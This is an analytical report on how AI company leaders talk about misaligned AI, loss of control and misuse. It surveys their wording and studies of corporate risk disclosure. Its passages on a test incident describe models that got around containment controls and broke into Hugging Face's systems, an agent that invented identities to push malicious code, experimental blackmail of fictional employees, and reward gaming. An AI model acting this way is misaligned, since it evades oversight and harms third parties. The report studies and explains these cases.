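# How AI company leaders publicly describe loss of control and misaligned AI

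## What loss of control, misalignment and misuse mean

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system, whatever the cause. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, traces the worry to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control from people eventually. Within ten years, the mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that nobody would be able to stop them.

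Since 2023, some of the people who build AI have given similar warnings. That year, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In September 2026, after AI models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests, Amodei said the industry needed to slow down.

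Company leaders now discuss these dangers in interviews, essays, hearings and documents for investors. Their statements matter because they see the systems before anyone else and also sell them. But a leader who mentions "AI risk" may mean an AI system that acts against its makers, a criminal who uses a capable AI system, or an ordinary malfunction.

### Three dangers that can come apart

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They set up a training process, run it on an enormous number of chips and then study the result. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that AI "is grown more than designed", and that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who ran them. A trained model can therefore end up with tendencies that nobody asked for.

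A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims or uses methods its developers and users did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. A model may also draw the wrong general lesson from its training. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

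Misuse is the harm people do when they use an AI system for a harmful purpose. A person intends the harm, even if the system does most of the work.

Three invented cases show that misalignment, loss of control and misuse can occur separately. Suppose an insurance company trains a model to handle complaints and rewards it for every case it closes. The model starts marking unanswered complaints as settled. A supervisor notices, switches the model off and goes back to the old software. The model was misaligned, but the company did not lose control of it.

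Suppose a water company hands its pumps to an AI system that does what the engineers intended. Then a faulty update cuts the link through which they send it commands. The system carries on with its last plan while the river rises and the reservoir overflows, and the engineers can't take over by hand because the company scrapped its manual valves years ago. They have lost control, though the system has no aim they would object to and nobody meant any harm. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) call such a cause a "pure malfunction" and argue that these malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem completely.

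In the last case, a thief asks a model to write messages that appear to come from a bank, and pensioners send him their savings. The model follows every instruction and would stop as soon as he told it to, so this is misuse by a person in full control of the model.

Pachocki separates goal alignment, roughly whether an AI tries to do the task in front of it, from value alignment, whether it holds to good principles in unclear or hostile situations. The thief's model has good goal alignment but poor value alignment. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that misaligned AI of human-level generality would pose catastrophic risks. But they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably serves its user will also serve one who intends harm. They think methods without this side effect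 are possible in principle.

These dangers can overlap. A person might cause loss of control on purpose by instructing an AI system to escape human oversight. Pachocki expects the line between misuse and misaligned action to blur as AI systems act more independently. He thinks an agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools and computers) that someone has trained to do harm is likely to go beyond what that person wanted.

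A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human power, or extinction. None of the invented cases is that severe. Misaligned AI, loss of control and misuse could each cause harm on that scale, but each can also cause far less.

### Disagreement over the term

Specialists disagree about what counts as loss of control. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The flooded reservoir probably would not qualify, because engineers could replace the system within days. The report's section on loss of control also focuses on the "active" kind, in which an AI system undermines oversight. It mostly leaves out the "passive" kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they are no longer in control.

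Other definitions are much broader. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior, even if the system is merely erratic and has no goal. Stix and colleagues quote a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that includes any system that pursues goals different from those its designers or operators intended. On a plain reading, the bill's definition covers the insurance company's model, even though one supervisor was able to switch it off.

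*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of this literature never establishes what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts something they depend on, such as the food supply. This is a useful correction, but the definition is broad, and the paper acknowledges that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. Executives who warn of "losing control" on podcasts seldom say which of these definitions they mean, so it makes sense to start from the ordinary meaning (people cannot correct, stop or contain the system) and ask about cause and severity separately.

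### Where the fault lies

People who describe a risk as misuse blame an outsider, such as a hacker, a terrorist or a hostile government, for harm done with a product that worked, while those who describe it as misalignment blame the product, and so the company that trained it. The international report's categories reflect the same distinction. According to *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the report treats malicious use as one category of risk and places loss of control in another, malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

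Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew the distinction more bluntly in an April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sorted dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks.) The paper's diagram gives the key driver of misuse as "The user is an adversary" and that of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary".

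Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded by imagining the same paper from a carmaker. In his version, Ford announces that it is studying the "car as an adversary". Asked what that means, the company says that it cannot rule out a car deciding to run over crowds of people, and that "this is a long-term research challenge". The comparison fits Anthropic as well as Google, since both build the same kind of product. It also shows why the subject is so awkward for a chief executive, because carmakers talk about drunk drivers and car thieves but do not tell customers that next year's car may deliberately harm them.

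The choice of which danger to address also affects who has to act. Shah and colleagues propose to prevent misuse by keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, which involves training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious users, restricting access to vetted customers and guarding the model against theft. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, security measures that treat the company's own model as an untrusted insider. The misuse measures mostly constrain customers and intruders, while the misalignment measures constrain the developer, which may have to hold a model back if they prove too weak.

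A company therefore has an obvious motive to prefer talking about misuse, though this is not evidence that its leaders do so. A company that sells a model with weak safeguards also shares responsibility when someone misuses it, and a warning that the model might outwit humanity can help advertise it.

Shah and colleagues also have a milder category, mistakes, in which the AI system causes harm without "knowing" that it will do so. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes. They use "knowing" very broadly, so even an instinctive bias picked up in training counts as misalignment rather than a mistake. The boundary is looser in everyday speech, and a company that calls an episode an error or a bug makes it sound like something engineers routinely fix.

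### The speakers

Fourteen people do most of the talking that matters here. They include heads of companies, founders and senior scientists.

| Company | Speaker | Post in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT | Sam Altman | Chief executive |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist |
| Anthropic, maker of Claude | Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan | Co-founder and chief science officer |
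| Anthropic | Jack Clark | Co-founder |
| Google DeepMind, maker of Gemini | Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chair; chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company |
| Google DeepMind | Shane Legg | Co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Senior vice president, head of the laboratory |
| xAI, maker of Grok, now within SpaceX | Elon Musk | Founder of xAI; chief executive of SpaceX |
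| Meta, owner of Facebook | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder and chief executive |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | Chairman and chief executive |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | Head of Microsoft AI |
| Nvidia, maker of AI chips | Jensen Huang | Co-founder and chief executive |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory | Liang Wenfeng | Founder |

In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up the daily running of Google DeepMind and that Kavukcuoglu, then its chief technology officer, would take over. Hassabis therefore made most of his statements since 2023 as its chief executive. Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive on 1 December 2026, according to *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026).

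Unlike the other companies, Nvidia makes its money mainly by selling the chips they use to train their models, so when Huang talks about a dangerous model, he usually means one built by a customer.

### Four questions to ask of any statement

Because the same few words can cover such different dangers, it helps to put four questions to anything these people say.

1. Does the AI itself act, or does a person use it?
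2. Whose model is it?
3. Is the danger present or future?
4. How bad is the outcome?

The 2023 extinction statement names the worst possible outcome but doesn't specify whether a machine or a person would cause it, whose model would be involved, or when it would happen. This vagueness probably helped the statement collect so many signatures, but it also means we can infer little from a signature about what the signer feared.

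Amodei's warning of September 2026 is far more specific. Veiga reports that Amodei thought AI agents acting as a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not spend more time on safeguards. In this scenario the AI itself acts, and the harm would be enormous but short of extinction. The warning is about the industry's models in general. Speakers who refer to "AI", "the industry" or "a competitor" admit nothing about their own product, as they would if they said "our model". Pachocki, writing the same week, described OpenAI's own agents overstepping their task in a break-in. He also mentioned similar incidents with another company's model, and concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

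A statement may separate present dangers from future ones. The DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays that Hassabis and Legg direct with the Google executive James Manyika, opened in September 2026 with an essay that does this. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the essay lists cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns and places loss of control in "future self-improving systems". Cybersecurity does not fit this division well, because AI agents had by then carried out break-ins that no human had asked for.

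Other speakers tie the danger to a level of ability and leave the date open. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* about "powerful AI", which he described as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought it might be one to two years away, or considerably further. Whether the danger is present or future then depends on how soon one expects such a system. Amodei added that he was not claiming certainty or even likelihood.

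Stix and colleagues sort loss of control into three grades, based on twelve scenarios from the literature that they placed along two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as harm can be, as in human extinction. They warn that the boundaries are not exact, and their figures use economic impact as a rough proxy for both axes. The scale still helps distinguish between executives' statements that sound alike. An executive who says that agents "sometimes do things we didn't intend" is describing deviation, while one who says that humanity may not keep control of its future is describing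 something close to strict loss of control, even if both call it a safety problem.

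## The words executives use for misaligned AI

On 12 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman took questions at an event in San Francisco run by StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. When someone in the audience asked for his best and worst cases for AI, he said the bad case was "lights out for all of us" and the best case was so good that you sound crazy when you start talking about it.

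The phrase describes how bad the outcome could be but not what would cause it. Altman went on to discuss causes, saying that in the short term he was more worried about "an accidental misuse case", in which someone gets hold of a very powerful system. He interrupted himself to say that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil", and that established AI safety thinkers unwittingly reveal something about themselves when they describe the AI they expect. He then said it was impossible to overstate the importance of safety and alignment work.

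Altman's answer is somewhat muddled. Misuse normally requires a person who intends harm, so it is unclear what accidental misuse would be. Alignment work mainly guards against systems that do things nobody wanted, so it seems odd for him to value it so highly if such systems don't worry him. He probably thought that careless or malicious people would cause harm first, and that misaligned AI, though not malicious, would be a serious danger later. Elsewhere in the interview he said that AGI safety deserved study as its own category, because irreversible situations were "so easy to imagine".

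Little of this reached newspaper readers. In *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, Bove (2023) put "lights-out for all of us" in the headline and left out the remark about misuse. Bove also wrote that Altman considered the technology's future a toss-up, although Altman's answer had contained no odds.

Several phrases, including "lights out", describe only an outcome. Others present the AI system as the one acting, and a third group, including "reliability" and "steering", describes the problem in engineering terms. "Superintelligence" and "doomerism" fit none of these groups, since superintelligence is a level of ability and doomerism is a way of talking.

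### Outcomes without a cause

Speakers have also used "loss of control" to describe quite different outcomes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Elon Musk and other executives called in March 2023 for a moratorium on new language models, for fear of losing "control of our civilization". That phrase does not specify whether a machine, a rival or nobody would have control afterwards.

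In July 2025 Altman used "loss of control" in a much narrower sense. At a conference for bankers held by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, a guest asked him what kept him up at night. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he described three frightening possibilities. The first was that an enemy of the United States might get superintelligence first and use it to design a bioweapon or take down the power grid. The second was "loss of control incidents", which he compared to a science-fiction film in which the AI refuses to let anyone turn it off. The third was that AI models might "accidentally take over the world" without rebelling, because people come to rely on systems they can't understand, until a president can do no better than follow the advice of "ChatGPT-7".

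In the ordinary sense, people lose control in both the film scenario and the accidental takeover, because in both they can no longer correct the system. Altman uses "loss of control" only for open defiance. He ranked defiance below misuse, though he called it "a very grave concern if it came to pass", and he spent far longer on the accidental version. The emphasis seems deliberate. The summary of his October 2025 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, lists "why accidental AI persuasion worries him more than intentional takeover". His imagery also hardly changed. In 2023 he described an AI that did not wake up and decide to be evil, and at the Federal Reserve he described models that "never wake up". Searching Altman's statements for "loss of control" will therefore miss much of what he has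 said about people losing the ability to correct AI.

In his answer to the bankers, Altman used "superintelligence" only when discussing misuse. The word describes how capable a system is, so a warning about superintelligence also has to say what the system does or what someone does with it, as Altman's did. When a speaker leaves that out, "superintelligence" stands for the danger itself, and listeners imagine different disasters, such as terrorist attacks or machines that won't switch off. The word also places the danger in a system that does not yet exist.

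Amodei mostly prefers the term "powerful AI". He defines it by a list of abilities and lists the dangers separately, which makes it easier to see which danger he means.

### The AI as the one acting

Amodei calls the danger from AI itself "autonomy risks". In his January 2026 essay, he asks readers to imagine advising a government on a country of 50 million geniuses that appears in a data center in about 2027. The adviser's first worry is the country's intentions: "Is it hostile, or does it share our values?" Amodei treats terrorists who hire the geniuses and dictators who own them as separate dangers, which he classes as misuse. "Autonomy risks" is therefore one of the clearer terms in use, because it excludes people deliberately using AI to do harm.

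The term doesn't indicate severity. Amodei uses it both for experiments in which a model blackmailed fictional employees and for the extermination of humanity. It doesn't obviously cover a system that escapes human control through a malfunction, with no goals of its own. "Autonomy" also describes something AI companies sell. In the same essay, Amodei writes that powerful AI will carry out long tasks "autonomously, in the way a smart employee would".

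Amodei's chapter on autonomy risks, the first danger on his list, has a second title, "I'm sorry, Dave". HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, says this line when it refuses an astronaut's order. Altman referred to the same scene at the Federal Reserve, but he used it to describe a scenario as "the sci-fi movie", grave but less pressing.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) offers a third reading, in which HAL is frightening because it followed the logic of its mission to the point of killing the crew. On that view, the film is about obedience and would be a good illustration of misaligned AI, since a system can pursue its assigned mission by methods nobody wanted, but a poor illustration of a machine that turns against its makers.

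"Rogue AI" suggests a system that used to keep to the rules and has stopped, which is what people mean when they call an elephant or a police officer rogue. In a single essay, Amodei cites a Roomba "going rogue" as something nobody fears and later writes of AI geniuses that might "go rogue and overpower humanity". He also calls terrorists "rogue actors", so he uses the adjective for both misaligned machines and people who misuse AI.

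"Rogue AI" is mostly a journalist's phrase. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, during a test. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted Altman as calling it "a significant security incident", which is much milder than the headline. A month later, a photo caption in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described agents that "escaped its control".

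By October the phrase had become a joke among people who buy AI rather than build it. In *Let AI go ‘a little bit rogue,’ says SharkNinja CIO*, Gerut (2026) reported on an executive at SharkNinja, a household appliance maker, who would rather her own company found the limits than someone else. A listener learns little from the word "rogue" when it can mean both this and the overthrow of humanity.

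Jakub Pachocki's "alien mind" also makes the AI an actor, though a strange one rather than a disobedient one.

### The engineering words

Other phrases make the same danger sound like a property that engineers can measure and improve. At the Federal Reserve, an economist asked Altman about AI systems that judge borrowers by patterns nobody wants them to use. Altman replied that the models were "so steerable", and that if you told one to ignore certain facts it would generally "really, really follow your intent". He used steerability as a selling point, to reassure, but he was talking about credit decisions, and it would be unfair to read his remark as a promise about agents with internet access.

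In January 2026 Amodei wrote of the need for a "science of reliably training and steering AI models". He described models as "unpredictable and difficult to control", and as prone to "undesired or strange behaviors". On pre-release defenses, he argued for seeking "safety and reliability in several different, independent ways". These are engineering terms, but the passages around them are among the most alarming that any chief executive has published. Amodei called the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and "poor controllability" a "recipe for existential danger". Whether a statement in this vocabulary is mild depends on whether the speaker explains what happens when the steering fails.

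Executives often use engineering terms without saying what the AI did or might do, so listeners can't judge how serious the problem is. "Undesired behavior" could describe a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a museum or an agent that attacks a power station. Engineering terms also suggest that someone is already fixing the fault. That may be true, but it is a claim about the state of the research, and executives should make it openly.

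"Misaligned" fits awkwardly among these words because "alignment" has a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines terms of this kind. To the public, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people. Engineers usually use it to mean training a model against a measurable substitute, such as the answers that human raters prefer. A company can benefit from the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when challenged. The paper calls this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting", and stresses that it can happen without any intent to deceive.

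Critics also point out that developers of hand-written programs would have called unintended behavior a bug, whereas "misaligned" makes it sound more like a difference of values. The complaint is fair, but the vocabulary also changed for a technical reason, because a trained model has no faulty line of code for a programmer to find and rewrite.

### "Doomerism" and the people who warn

Speakers who use the word "doomerism" shift the subject from AI to the people who worry about it. In his essay, Amodei defines it as the belief that doom is inevitable, and more broadly as thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He says some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this caused a backlash that left the issue polarized.

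The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads this as a slur. He attributes the backlash mainly to a campaign by people with money and power at stake. He also finds it ironic that the chief executive of a company called Anthropic complains about religion and science fiction in an essay that opens with a scene from Carl Sagan's *Contact*. The heading borrowed from HAL strengthens his point.

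The blogger's more serious objection is to how Amodei describes doomerism. Amodei ties it to the argument that training will inevitably produce AI systems that seek power, and says this argument depends on the AI being obsessed with one narrow goal. The blogger calls that a straw man. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, to show that the number of goals is irrelevant, because power is useful to a system whether it has one goal or a hundred.

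Amodei labels the pessimists before he answers them, and a reader who accepts the label may feel that their argument needs no further reply. He then argues that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and that simple theories have a poor record of predicting what models do.

Others have used the term less carefully. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, contrasted people who expect everyone to live by the beach and paint watercolors with "the doomers", who he said have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". But the people he was criticizing are mainly pessimistic about AI. In 2023 Altman similarly suggested that safety thinkers reveal something about themselves. Both remarks describe the people making predictions about AI, and neither bears on whether those predictions are right.

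Executives who warn against doomerism can also be accused of it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied the "doomer" label to Coxon's warning. Days later Amodei published his own warning about AI seizing the internet. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, listed Amodei's warning and Coxon's resignation as part of "the latest round of AI doomsaying", eight months after Amodei had told people to avoid doomerism.

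### Is mild wording a euphemism?

The case against mild wording is that it gives the many people who would rather not hear the message an easy way to avoid it. Amodei, as thezvi puts it, talks about "autonomy" when he could say "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". A legislator who skims the headings might think "autonomy risks" refers to self-driving cars.

The charge of euphemism fits the heading better than the essay. A few paragraphs later, Amodei describes AI systems that conclude it is "justifiable to exterminate humanity" because humans eat animals. The charge is stronger against short statements, where the audience gets only the mild phrase.

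One reply is that milder terms are more accurate. Misaligned AI covers a range of outcomes, starting with misbehavior in a laboratory, and "everyone dies" describes only one of them. Amodei explicitly rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable, so he would be claiming more than he believes if he used that phrase for the whole range.

Another reply is that dramatic words give machines human motives. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks such language makes the problem of control "much harder than it already is". Ahmed adds that the language is convenient for the companies, because the more an agent seems to act on its own, the less anyone asks about the people who built it. He borrows Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering". Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, describes a shell game in which the designer,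 the business that deploys the system, its client and the end user can each say that nobody knows yet who is responsible.

It seems that corporate writing can blur the question of fault even without dramatic words such as "rogue." *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyzed 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found that they spread responsibility across companies, users and governments but left accountability unclear.

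Some critics think the alarming words are themselves marketing. If so, an executive who said "everyone dies" more often would help the company. AlgorithmWatch notes that the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes, whereas AI executives advertise theirs, and argues that this draws attention away from the harm their products already do.

Much of this dispute comes from treating two faults as one. The blogger objects to words that hide how bad things could be, while Seth and Ahmed object to words that imply a machine has a rebellious character. A speaker can avoid both faults by saying, for example, "The model broke into another company's servers," which is blunt but makes no claim about what the model felt or wanted.

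### A break-in during a test

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In its first account, in July 2026, OpenAI explained that it had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, on a benchmark of hacking ability. It had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intruder and contained it.

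| Word or phrase | Does it fit? | Who or what seems to be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Lights out" | No, the harm was far too small | Nobody in particular |
| "Superintelligence" | No, the models of mid-2026 were capable enough | A future system |
| Misuse | No, nobody asked for the break-in | A malicious user |
| "Rogue AI" | Partly: the models crossed limits, but in the course of a task people had set | The machine |
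| "Loss of control" | For a time, until Hugging Face contained the agent | Whoever was supposed to be in control |
| "Autonomy risk" | Yes, though it gives no idea of the scale | The AI system, and less directly its developer |
| "Security incident" | Yes, but it would fit any burglary by computer | Weak defenses, or an unnamed intruder |
| "Unintended behavior" | Yes, but it would also fit a spelling mistake | An imperfect product |
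| "Misaligned AI" | Yes, the models used methods their developer did not want | The training, and so the developer |

The mildest phrases are not the most exact. Altman's statement opens with "We had a significant security incident", which is calm and attributes no motives to anyone, but the victim of an attack would use the same words. The security incident happened to Hugging Face, and an OpenAI product caused it. The charge of euphemism seems right here, even though Altman did add that it happened "during evaluation of our models".

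OpenAI's August wording is better. The company described actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and listed what the models did, including their use of unauthorized channels. The phrase is still slightly ambiguous, because an agent that breaks in to score well is serving the literal goal of its task while defeating the purpose of the test. This could count as disobedience or as too much obedience, and people have long asked the same question about HAL.

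"Rogue," by contrast, makes the event vivid but leaves out the people who chose to run capable hacking models with fewer safeguards. Archer (2026), who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, denies that the incident was rogue AI. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, argues that the idea contradicts itself because it imagines an intelligence general enough to overpower everyone yet unable to notice that its literal instructions have become absurd. Archer argues that today's language models extend whatever story they are given and cannot question it, so what looks like rebellion is the limit of their intelligence.

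That may be a good reason to drop the word, but it is not much reason to worry less about the systems, which the essay acknowledges still pose risks. Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with the same intruder whether it was rebellious or merely unable to reflect. An agent that can get through a company's defenses and cannot tell when it should stop fits the definition of misaligned AI very well.

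Human instructions don't fully explain the models' behavior either, though Seth thought the agents in an Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". OpenAI's staff told their models to hack, but they also built controls to keep the models offline, and the models got around them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos model invented online identities to push malicious code into a public software project. According to Ahmed, the institute said this showed risks around "autonomy and deception" arising "without specific prompting".

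"Misaligned" therefore fits the break-in best. It implies that the fault lies in the training, and so with the company that did the training, but only indirectly. LaCroix and colleagues reasonably argue that an older word such as "defect" would leave less doubt about who has to answer for the result. No single term covers the decision to reduce the safeguards, so an executive would need a full sentence, such as "We weakened our models' refusals for a test and failed to contain them, and they broke into another company."

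## How often executives name misaligned AI as a catastrophic risk

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often AI company leaders name misaligned AI, rather than misuse or job losses, as a catastrophic risk. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the study of AI discourse at scale as still "relatively small". Researchers have counted related things, and campaigners and journalists have collected many of the leaders' statements. This work supports a rough ranking of which leaders talk about extreme risks most, but not a rate for any of them.

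### What companies put in writing

The best numbers come from company documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They searched 539 of the companies' public documents, including annual reports and policies, for 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model coded the relevant passages, and people checked the results. They counted a company as recognizing a risk even if it did so in only one sentence.

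Of the 100 largest companies, 13 develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged the risk of discrimination by AI systems, but only two acknowledged misalignment. The average developer acknowledged about eight of the 24 risks, or a third, so misalignment was acknowledged less than half as often as the average risk. Saeri and colleagues classed excessive delegation to AI separately, under "loss of human agency", which four of the 100 companies acknowledged.

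By contrast, 35 of the 100 acknowledged that people could use AI for weapons or cyberattacks. That seems to fit the suspicion that companies would rather talk about misuse, though the gap among the 13 developers is better evidence. A bank that warns about hackers using AI is describing an attack on itself, and it has much less reason to discuss misaligned models than a company that trains them.

Even that gap is weak evidence about individual leaders, because a chief executive may talk freely on a podcast about something that the annual report omits. The sample also covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the break-ins of that summer.

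De and colleagues, whose study showed how companies spread responsibility for safety, did include OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Google. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "safety", and had finished collecting their 75 documents by July 2025. These documents discuss dangers ranging from biased answers to terrorists with bioweapons and systems that act against their designers' intentions. Google, for example, discussed deceptive alignment, in which a system recognizes that its aims conflict with human instructions and deliberately gets around its safeguards.

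So at least some companies describe misaligned AI in their own publications. But De and colleagues studied how companies use the language of safety to build authority, and they don't report how often each danger appears. They also left out commentary by individual authors, which includes most of what executives publish under their own names.

### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

One of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers whether a company and its leaders publicly recognize that AI could cause a catastrophe. The criteria are how often, how specifically and how prominently they talk about it. The institute's staff collect blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but leave out technical papers, system cards and safety frameworks.

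The first column of findings below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025).

| Company | Do they discuss extreme risks? July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly and proactively | Historically among the most consistent; warnings now sharper |
| OpenAI | Sometimes | Sometimes; Altman slightly more optimistic than he used to be |
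| Google DeepMind | Its leaders do so regularly in interviews; Google's leaders do not | The same |
| Meta | Rarely | Little in the past, more since a change of leadership in 2025 |
| xAI | The company does not; Musk does | The same |
| DeepSeek | Neither the company nor its leadership does | Researchers and policy staff do a little more |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), China | The company does not; its leaders do | The same, with its leaders more active |
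| Alibaba Cloud, China | Not in the index | Rarely |
| Mistral, France | Not in the index | Rarely; its leaders dismiss the idea |

The change at DeepSeek first appeared in the late 2025 edition, in which the Future of Life Institute cited a pessimistic conference speech by Chen Deli, a researcher at the company. Chen worried that AI would free people from work altogether and so disrupt society, which is a different concern from loss of control. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is poor evidence of what he thinks.

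These findings are a helpful summary, but they don't measure how often leaders name misaligned AI, and a leader could do well on this indicator without ever mentioning it. The institute counts "societal-scale disruption" as an extreme risk, along with mass casualties and threats to human existence. Its first example for Anthropic in July 2025 was Amodei's warning that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Another was his warning to Congress about bioweapons, which concerns misuse.

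The institute includes frequency among its criteria but describes it with words such as "regularly" and "sometimes" instead of numbers. It also carries old quotations forward, so the evidence for Musk in the 2026 edition goes back to a remark from 2014.

The indicator also has no grade of its own. Seven outside experts review the evidence and give each company one grade for the whole "Information Sharing" domain, which contains ten indicators. These include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbot and whether it answered the institute's survey. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. In July 2026 Anthropic received a B+ and xAI a D, though Musk had told a jury that spring that AI "could kill us all".

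The institute also campaigns on AI risk. It published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, and strong public support. Another indicator in the same domain records whether a company has endorsed that statement. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and the institute counts signatures on it as evidence of openness about extreme risks. (Not every reviewer graded every domain, so he may not have graded this one.)

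Most of the quotations come with links, and none of this is a reason to distrust them. A few of the dates are wrong. For example, the institute dates an October 2023 *Guardian* interview with Hassabis to 2024. The bigger concern is that the institute wants leaders to warn about extinction and also decides what counts as a good record of doing so.

### What executives say for themselves

The journalist Garrison Lovely compiled executives' statements up to December 2024 because he thought the press had paid too little attention to what the heads of the largest technology companies said about AI doomsday. He had been examining the claim that Big Tech invented the fear of it.

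Most of the Big Tech leaders in it are dismissive or reassuring. Jensen Huang told the *New Yorker* that AI was no different from "how microwaves work". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in December 2023 that powerful AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called AI an existential risk but emphasized misuse. This is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction is a Big Tech marketing campaign, because one would expect the biggest companies to take part.

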